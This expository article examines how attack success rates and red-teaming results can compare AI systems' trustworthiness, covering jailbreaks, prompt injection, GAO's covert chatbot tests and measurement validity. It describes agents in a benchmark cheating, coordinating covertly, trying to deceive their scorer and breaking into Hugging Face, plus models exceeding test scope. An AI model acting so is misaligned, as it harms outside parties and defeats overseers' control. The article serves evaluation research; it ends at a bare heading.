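# Measured Resistance to Attack as a Basis for Comparing AI Systems' Trustworthiness

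## What it means to measure resistance to attack

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is deliberately trying to break it. Companies that sell chatbots, coding assistants and other products based on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and running filters that catch some of what the training misses. Criminals and pranksters try to get past these safeguards. Researchers and hired testers do too, and they count how often they succeed. People now routinely use these counts as evidence that one system is safer than another.

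Much of the vocabulary comes from adversarial machine learning, a research field older than large language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines its subject as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. It excludes ordinary cybersecurity breaches, such as a thief using an administrator's password, though these may do an AI company just as much damage.

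### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A product can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse, just as people can trust a swindler or distrust an honest stranger.

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, apply the distinction to AI. They treat trust as a user's willingness to use a system's results in making decisions, and trustworthiness as a property the system has only in relation to a task. A nuclear nonproliferation analyst and a curious student may ask the same chatbot the same question, but the analyst needs far more from it before relying on the answer.

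People can therefore trust a system too much or too little. Research on automation calls relying too much on a machine misuse and relying too little on it disuse, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) recounts. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Experimenters typically check for this by making a tool more or less trustworthy and observing whether people's reliance on it changes.

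An attack test measures how well a system resists attack, regardless of what people think of the product, whereas a customer survey measures how much people trust it. Resistance to attack is only part of trustworthiness, since a system that resists every attack may still be inaccurate, biased or opaque.

### Models and systems

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers (its parameters) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Most people use a model only as part of a deployed system, in which the operator has placed hidden instructions (the system prompt) ahead of whatever the user types. One filter may screen the user's message before the model receives it, and another may screen the reply. The operator may also keep logs, limit the number of queries, and have staff who ban accounts. Vassilev and colleagues list all of these among the defences that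 an operator can add at deployment.

Two companies can thus build products of very different robustness on the same model. Filters add less protection if they fail on the same inputs as the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures, which can happen because many filters are language models too.

The difference affects what a test result describes. If testers attack a chatbot through its public website, they measure the whole system, including any filters, as it was that day. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that operators of closed systems often update them without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version they tested. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model without the filters, and retrain it to stop refusing. A good score for the filtered version on the developer's own website is therefore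 weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the download.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

Two kinds of attack dominate the testing of language models. The first is the jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack through direct prompting that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. For example, an operator might tell a homework helper to give hints but never final answers. A pupil asks for the answer to exercise 12, and the helper declines. The pupil then jailbreaks the helper by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads out the solution, and the helper writes the play with the solution included.

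In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the system will process for the user. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to summarise a web page of kettle reviews. The page's owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to end every summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection worked. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instruction.

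The pineapple is harmless, but an assistant with access to the shopper's email might also follow a planted instruction to forward messages to a stranger. This weakness exists because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website treats what a visitor typed into a form as a command to its database. Injections also differ from jailbreaks in that they often harm the user, whereas a jailbreak serves the user's own ends, possibly at the expense of third parties.

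Red teaming is the organised search for such failures. The NIST taxonomy's glossary describes it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. It began as a way to learn *what* can go wrong, and a red team would produce a list of flaws for the developer to fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people increasingly use it to produce numbers as well.

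### A first measurement

The most common of these numbers is the attack success rate (ASR). In the simplest kind of test, testers write 100 attack goals, each a harmful request or action they will try to get the system to carry out, and make one attempt at each. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, decides from each response whether the attack succeeded. If the judge counts seven successes, the ASR is 7%.

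In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, slightly simplified, the calculation is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ).

Pᵢ is one of the n plain requests, such as the request for the answer to exercise 12. τ is the transformation the attacker applies to it, here wrapping it in a play. L is the system under test, with its system prompt and other settings, and L(τ(Pᵢ)) is its response. The judge, J, compares that response with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum counts the successes, and dividing by n converts the count to a share.

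Behind the 7% lie four choices: the goals, the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts.

The 7% figure correctly describes what happened in those 100 attempts, but people who quote such figures usually want to draw a broader conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Although the percentages are indisputable, calling the new treatment better assumes that the result extends to patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is the right measure, leaving out side effects and price. Similarly, "system A is safer than system B" is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet, and it assumes that the ASR measures what the speaker means by safe.

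### From altered images to open-ended language

The idea of scoring a system under attack is older than language models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 that certain inputs could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such inputs using a neural network's gradients, which indicate how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Most of the work that followed was on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. A few well-chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, could make a classifier label a cat as a dog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

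Image researchers could define both the attack and the failure exactly. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called the attack budget, usually written ε. Failure meant a wrong label. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives the standard measure, adversarial accuracy, which is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly under every change within the budget. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 unaltered images right, and 40 of them stay right under every change within the budget, its adversarial accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate (ASR) is similar, but its numerator counts failures instead of successes.

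Classifiers with the same score at a single budget can differ greatly in robustness. Siedel and colleagues imagine two that both score 0%, although one withstands every change up to just below the budget and the other fails at the slightest change. They prefer to report the adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest change that flips the label, averaged over the images. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, instead measured how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows. They first divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy at the start of the range, because otherwise a model that starts higher can look more robust. The correction mattered in their experiments because one network design labelled about 99% of unaltered handwritten digits correctly but at most about 80% of photographs of objects. The digit models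 were still more robust after the correction.

The same concern with a fair baseline shapes an early general proposal, the Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017). Robustness there is the share of an algorithm's usefulness that survives a manipulation:

Robustness = U(A, M(X)) / U(A, X),

where U is whatever measure of usefulness the user cares about, A the algorithm, X the data and M the manipulation. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time, and 45% of the time under attack, has a robustness of 0.5. To compare k algorithms against m manipulations, one runs all k × m pairings and then, if one must have a single winner, averages them, perhaps with more weight on the likelier attacks. The proposal also puts a price on defence. If a fraction q of inputs is hostile, hardening an algorithm pays only when the benefit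 under attack exceeds (1 − q)/q times the cost in normal use. With one hostile input in ten, the benefit has to be more than nine times the cost.

Most of this carries over to language models, but the budget does not. Rando and colleagues explain that a budget made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If the attacker replaces the cat with a photograph of a dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the classifier is correct. The limit on pixel changes was a proxy for the picture staying the same. A developer who wants a chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb wants this to hold for *every* input, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to any particular starting text and may use role play, long conversations or strange encodings.

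Defining "close" for text would also be difficult. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the plain word may answer one containing the drawn word, although the two requests mean the same thing.

It is also harder to tell when a chatbot has failed. Deciding whether a paragraph is harmful may take an expert, whereas whether a label is wrong is a matter of fact. Some attacks counted as successes produce nothing new, as when a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise traces the difficulty to the ambiguity of natural language and of the behaviour developers are aiming for.

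One could impose a bound anyway, for example by allowing attackers only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this option, as well as the view that researchers have mostly declined it because real attackers observe no such limits. They would still like to see more work on narrow, well-defined problems of this kind, since progress on them can at least be measured. For a comparison of commercial chatbots, however, the objection about real attackers seems decisive. Testers then have to replace ε with a convention about effort that they choose themselves, such as a number of attempts or a list of methods.

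### Tested and proved resistance

The loss of a natural bound also determines what kind of evidence is available. An empirical result shows that none of the attacks tried worked, whereas a certified result uses a mathematical argument to show that no attack in a defined class can work.

Attacks and certification set opposite limits on the adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Every successful attack sets an upper limit. If a change of size 5 fools the classifier, the distance is at most 5, and a better attack may lower that limit to 3. Certification sets a lower limit by establishing that no change smaller than, say, 1 can flip the label. The distance is then between 1 and 3. Failed attacks cannot set a lower limit, however many there are, because the next one may succeed. In image research, some defences withstood the standard attacks and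 then failed against stronger ones.

Certification exists for image classifiers. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, it provably remains the most common under any change to the image up to a certain total size. The guarantee usually covers only some of the test images, and the noise reduces accuracy. Formal verification goes further and checks the network's arithmetic using mathematical logic. Researchers first did this for small networks and have since extended it to larger ones, but Vassilev and colleagues still consider the computation it requires and the narrow range of operations it supports serious limits.

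To prove anything, both methods need a defined set of inputs and a defined failure. Large language models have neither, at least for properties such as "never gives harmful help", and their size would strain the verification tools even if they did. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "little hope" of building defences for them on principled foundations. Vassilev and colleagues write that most defences against attacks on machine learning are empirical, used because they appear to work. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it.

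Comparisons of large language models therefore rest on empirical results. A successful attack proves that a model has a vulnerability, but an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% doesn't prove that it has none. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

Testing is still worthwhile. The theoretical result is that a triggering prompt exists, not that it can be found quickly, and systems may differ greatly in how long the search takes. Vassilev and colleagues similarly defend testing before release because, by closing off many routes, it can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to spend. Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may well be harder to attack than their predecessors, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case, since most models could still be made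 to produce something harmful.

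## Why test results should count for more than claims or reputation, and what they leave out

A failed attack proves little, but people who have to choose between AI systems cannot wait for proof. A hospital buying a chatbot has to rely on the developer's claims, the product's reputation, or the results of attacks by outsiders. The attack results deserve the most weight in judging how well a system resists attack, but they measure only part of what makes it trustworthy.

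### What developers publish

Developers know their own systems best, and the leading ones publish a good deal about them, but each developer decides what to test and how to present the results. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, observes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. Such a comparison shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it resists attack well or better than a rival's model. If one developer cuts the attack success rate (ASR) against its model from 80% to 40%, and another cuts its rate from 6% to 5%, the first can advertise a much larger improvement even though attacks on its model still succeed eight times as often.

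Most of what developers disclose appears in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. The technology news site VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and some earlier models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the comparison still shows how two careful companies can publish figures that can't be compared directly.

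Anthropic reported how the attack success rate rose as the attacker got more tries. On one test, an automated attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. On another, in which the model operated a computer, the attacker never succeeded in 200 attempts. The published figures for OpenAI's o1 were for single attempts, with success rates of 6% for harmful text and 5% for malicious code. These results don't establish which company's model is more robust, because the attacks and goals differed as well as the number of tries. Comparing OpenAI's 5% with Anthropic's 63.0% would make o1 look far more robust, while comparing it with the 4.7% would make the two look about equal.

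VentureBeat warns against comparing such figures, but its own table puts them side by side. One row lists 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 5% for o1 and 89% for GPT-5. The 89% came from outside firms, which tested GPT-5 with their own methods before OpenAI patched it, so the row doesn't show that GPT-5 was almost 18 times as easy to attack as OpenAI's older o1.

A single-attempt figure suits a threat like mass phishing, in which a criminal tries the same trick once on each of a million people, while a figure for repeated attempts suits a patient attacker with one target. A buyer has trouble comparing the companies' results because each company chose its own measure, and nobody can convert one into the other afterwards.

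A long, detailed report may also fail to support its own conclusion. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that argument using non-public material from the company. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The claim may still have been true, but a customer who read only the report would have had trouble noticing the gap.

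### What reputation rests on

Reputation is a weaker guide to resistance than a developer's own tests. People form their opinion of a chatbot from its name, the news and their own conversations with it, and hardly any of those conversations are attacks. Someone can use a chatbot every day for a year, find it polite and helpful, and learn nothing about what it does when a skilled person tries to break it. A survey of which AI companies people trust would collect these same impressions, so adding respondents would not make it a test of resistance.

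A developer's fame also doesn't indicate how robust its products are. FAR.AI tested one model from each of four well-known developers under the same conditions and found that the cost to break them varied more than a hundredfold.

### Four covert tests by a government auditor

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular chatbots according to usage statistics. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October and released in November, describes the tests.

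After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios. In one, the tester sought a plan for a bomb that would cause mass casualties, and in the other, a plan for an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and ran the experiment once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

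*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the tests, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer. Each test was to end when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

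All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each also resisted to some extent, and GAO lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts among the responses. The investigators bypassed these safeguards using what they call common techniques, which they did not publish.

Because the early attacks failed, a customer who typed in one or two harmful requests would probably have received a refusal from every product and come away reassured about all of them. Only persistent attacks revealed the weaknesses, so a reputation based on casual use can mislead.

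GAO also checked the quality of the plans, which many tests of chatbots omit. Investigators consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested sites. They found mistakes, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets, according to Mascaro (2026), *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO nonetheless judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack in all four cases. According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

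GAO achieved all four of the goals it set, which would be an ASR of 100% in a simple attack test. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. The two figures are compatible because GAO counted plans obtained and OpenAI counted individual answers. The plan is the better unit for someone worried about an actual attack, since the attacker loses nothing by collecting hundreds of refusals along the way. In an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, granted that refusals show safeguards at work but pointed out that the investigators still got what they were after.

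Four successes are enough to refute a strong claim, such as that the safeguards on these products reliably stop a persistent amateur. None of the companies quite made that claim. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. This is a reasonable approach, but in GAO's tests the layers failed together, at least for long enough to let a plan through.

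The tests provide almost no evidence about which chatbot is the most robust. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, and the design cannot support one. GAO ran one test per chatbot, used different scenarios, and labelled the products A to D without disclosing which was which. One successful attack shows that a product can fail but hardly shows how often, since a product that fails half the time could easily produce the same result as one that always fails.

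The usual argument for outside tests, that other people can repeat them, is only partly true of GAO's. GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons, and Anthropic replied that it could not verify the findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the spring. GAO could check whether they had improved by running the same four tests again, but the public could not. FAR.AI's method is easier to repeat because it runs one automated set of attacks against every model and can run it again on the next release, although FAR.AI also withheld some attacks.

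Even so, the outside test has an advantage over a system card or a good reputation. The tester did not build the product, and the test could reveal failures that the maker would not have chosen to publish.

### What resistance to attack leaves out

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Resistance to attack falls mainly under "secure and resilient", but it also affects safety and privacy, since prompt injections can expose a user's email. Tests of resistance do not measure whether software that screens job applications is fair, or whether anyone can explain its decisions. NIST adds that working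 on the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one often weakens another. For example, a chatbot could achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but it would be useless.

The most obvious thing that tests of resistance to attack leave out is accuracy. Researchers at Forum AI asked more than 3,100 questions about the news, using the same four chatbots that GAO tested. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A voter could get one of these answers by asking an ordinary question, without trying to make the chatbot fail.

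Some chatbots also do harm without an attacker's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had testers pose as teenagers with violent thoughts. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of ten chatbots helped them plan attacks, and that one encouraged violence in seven test cases. It told a user to use a gun against the head of a health insurance company, although the user had not asked for a method. An ASR misses such a reply because it only measures whether testers can extract things they listed in advance.

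A striking case from July 2026 involved no outside attacker. OpenAI was running experiments with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. To complete a task, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called the flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from the agents' messages and reasoning.

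OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. A fault in the benchmark had made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly, so they looked for a way to deceive or alter the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. As Wijk and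 colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade.

Nobody had jailbroken these agents or planted instructions in what they read, so even thorough tests of resistance to jailbreaks would have had nothing to detect. Later the same month, FAR.AI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. That result and the break-in concern different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

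One objection with some force is that the break-in happened inside a developer's laboratory and not in a product that anyone had bought. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that they were running without the cyber safeguards of its released models. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer would see such behaviour. Filters built to stop hackers might have stopped some of it, but only by luck, because their makers design them around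 what a malicious user might ask, and here the request was legitimate.

METR's review of a later Anthropic report raises a subtler difficulty about why a system seems safe. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do harm on that scale. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or training, and did not think the company had come close to ruling out misalignment.

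Reassurance of this kind does not last as models improve, and attack scores can have the same problem. If the judge counts an attack as successful only when the model writes malware that runs, a model too weak to write any will get a good score, and so will a stronger model that reliably refuses, even though their successors may behave very differently.

### Proxy, requirement or evidence

People use attack results in three ways, and each needs a separate answer. Some treat robustness as a stand-in for trustworthiness in general, some require it for particular uses, and some count it as one piece of evidence among several.

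The evidence gives no good reason to infer honesty, accuracy or restraint from a low ASR. Robustness could be a sign of broader care, since FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, and a developer that works that hard on one thing may work hard on others. But the two models that withstood the attacks in its tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies' agents broke into other people's systems. This does not make the two firms worse than their competitors. They looked for incidents and disclosed them, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. With so few developers and such uneven disclosure, nobody could establish a correlation between robustness and those other qualities in either direction.

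The case for robustness is much stronger when it is treated as a requirement for some uses. It is decisive when a hostile person can get text or other input to the system and a successful attack would do serious harm that nothing else would prevent. An assistant that reads email from strangers and can also make payments meets both conditions. So does a public chatbot that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. High accuracy does not make up for poor robustness in either case. An assistant that drafts excellent replies is still unfit for the job if a stranger can get it to empty the account by sending it a message.

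A laboratory might instead use a model to tabulate readings from its own instruments. Strangers cannot easily reach the model, and the most likely harm is a wrong number, so the laboratory should choose the more accurate model even if it is easier to jailbreak. Many uses lie between these examples, and the buyer can often change how exposed the model is or how much harm it could do. If no available assistant is robust enough to handle both strangers' email and payments, taking away the assistant's power to make payments is better than settling for the least bad score.

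Any requirement for resistance to attack has to set a threshold short of perfection. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to malicious use, so requiring perfect resistance would exclude every product on the market. For some harms, the threshold matters more to governments than to customers because, as FAR.AI points out, an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. A university that chooses the most robust chatbot protects its own systems and perhaps its reputation, but a stranger could still use a weaker product to help build a weapon. Preventing that would require every capable model available to the attacker to meet the threshold.

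For everything else, an attack result is one piece of evidence, and a buyer learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. FAR.AI itself says its best results are "not a certificate of safety". A buyer comparing two tutoring programs for adults might reasonably let a large difference in robustness break a tie, but should first find out which teaches better.

### When only the developer has the evidence

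Outsiders can attack a public product, but they often cannot tell what happened internally. After GAO's tests, two of the companies deleted parts of the chat histories, and Brinsa notes that the agency could not determine whether this was a safeguard or an error. Another company suspended the covert account after testing had finished. Judging whether such measures would catch a real attacker in time requires logs and procedures that only the company can inspect.

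Misbehaviour without an attacker is even harder to find from outside. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of test runs and identified three incidents. It had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then screened about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this screening flagged. No customer or government auditor could have carried out that search from a public website. Nor could they have checked much of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the company's training methods, the monitoring of its internal use of AI, and models it had not released. The report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case their good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to how they behave otherwise.

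Vendor evidence is therefore indispensable on these matters, and the best way to correct for its partiality is to let outsiders examine it. The Hugging Face investigation shows what they can add. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Locking up the solutions would not remove that motive, so the difference matters for preventing another break-in.

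Outsiders who depend on a company's cooperation are not fully independent of it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic had the right to make redactions and to veto publication, but used neither right.

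The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and could still redact such information, but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

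## Fixing the conditions of the comparison

Two testers can each publish an attack success rate (ASR) for a chatbot but have measured different things. One may have attacked a finished product with its filters on, while the other attacked a bare model. They may also have tried to get different outputs, such as bomb plans or dating advice. Before comparing the rates, a reader has to find out what each tester attacked, under what conditions, and with what goals.

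### The threat model

Computer security specialists describe the conditions of an attack in a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to jailbreaks, using a threat model with three parts, written (s, 𝒟, C).

The success criterion, s, determines which responses count as a success for the attacker. It is an ideal, like the judgments of an expert who applies a company's policy without mistakes. Testers have no such expert, so they use the judge J in the ASR formula as a substitute.

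𝒟 is the distribution of goals, meaning all the harmful requests the tester cares about and the weight of each. The requests in a test are only a sample from 𝒟.

The conditions, C, cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the attacker's money, time, knowledge and access to the system.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a novice could get help with a biological weapon through a paid API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers' own software sends requests to a model. One possible threat model is:

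| Part | Choice for this question | Choice that would change the question |
|---|---|---|
| s | The response gives specific, correct steps that bring someone without laboratory training closer to a weapon | The response does not refuse |
| 𝒟 | Requests that a novice would think of making, at each stage of the project | Technical questions written by virologists |
| C | Ordinary paid account, filters on, English, public jailbreaks only, two weeks of evenings and $500 | Filters off, professional red team, no time limit |

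FAR.AI's test, described in full in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), comes fairly close to this. The testers used the developers' own APIs with the usual safeguards in place, and biology was one of their five domains. But half of their goals are technical requests that a novice might not know how to make, and an experienced red-teamer assembled a third of their attacks. The result is therefore only indirectly relevant to the regulator's question.

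### Comparable quantities and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs: the quantities have to be comparable, and the measurements have to be valid.

An ASR is an estimate of an unknown true value, the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. Comparing two estimates makes sense only if comparing the true values would. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a clinical trial. Suppose the researchers reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. More patients live for two years than for three on any treatment, so the new one would look better even if it were no more effective. Enrolling more patients would make each estimate more precise, but the two survival rates still wouldn't be comparable. Testers make the same mistake when they allow a single attempt per goal against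 one system and hundreds against another, or when they leave the filters on for one and switch them off for the other.

Valid measurement requires each ASR to be a good estimate of its own true value. A test fails this requirement if its goals don't represent 𝒟 or if its judge often departs from s. The definition of success must also be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error, but the result would not measure safety.

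Giving every system the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, and some valid comparisons require different tests. If a developer has trained its latest model on the test's questions, that model's score no longer measures the same thing as the previous model's. To compare how much toxic speech a system produces for English and French speakers in Canada, testers need one definition of toxic speech, but they have to write the prompts and judge the answers separately in each language.

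### Bare model or finished product

Outside testers do not all get the same access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three levels of access for OpenAI's external evaluators: the standard API with its normal filters, an API with the filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" or base model, which has neither filters nor training to refuse.

Testing with the filters on shows what a customer or an attacker would face on the day of the test, and favours developers with strong filters. Testing with them off shows what protection remains if someone gets past the filters, and favours developers who have trained the model itself to refuse. Testing a helpful-only model shows how much help an attacker could get after defeating every safeguard. That matters for judging how dangerous the model is, but its ASR would not measure resistance, because the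 model was never trained to refuse.

A model's measured resistance can depend heavily on whether it is tested with its system-level filters. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reports that an early variant with these filters disabled rarely refused requests on a task about evading biological screening, while variants with full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen every request refused throughout, and would not have known that the refusals had for a time depended almost entirely on the filters.

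In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues also sent their goals to each model without any jailbreak and recorded how often the API blocked a request before the model generated anything. The API blocked 100% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in every domain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it blocked at least 80% of the biology and cybersecurity requests but less than 3% of the chemistry requests, so the model itself had to refuse nearly all of those. Claude Fable 5's good result is therefore evidence about the product, but it gives a buyer little evidence of what the model would do without the blocking.

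Open-weight models complicate the choice because anyone can run them without filters. For its December 2026 safety index, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested proprietary models through the developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

This favours the proprietary models, which keep their filters. It is still the right design for the attacker's question, and it may even overstate the open-weight models' resistance, since an attacker could also retrain them to stop refusing. But the comparison is misleading for a hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters. That hospital needs to test the model and filters together.

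MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, avoided the mismatch by leaving proprietary systems out. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested only open-weight models, eight in all, because this let them control who retained the test prompts and because some companies' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. They ranked eligible models by the previous month's downloads and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes, to keep their own preferences out of the selection. The method can also test models with added safeguards, which they expect to do better, but these first results don't cover the chatbots most people use.

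### Settings that move the score

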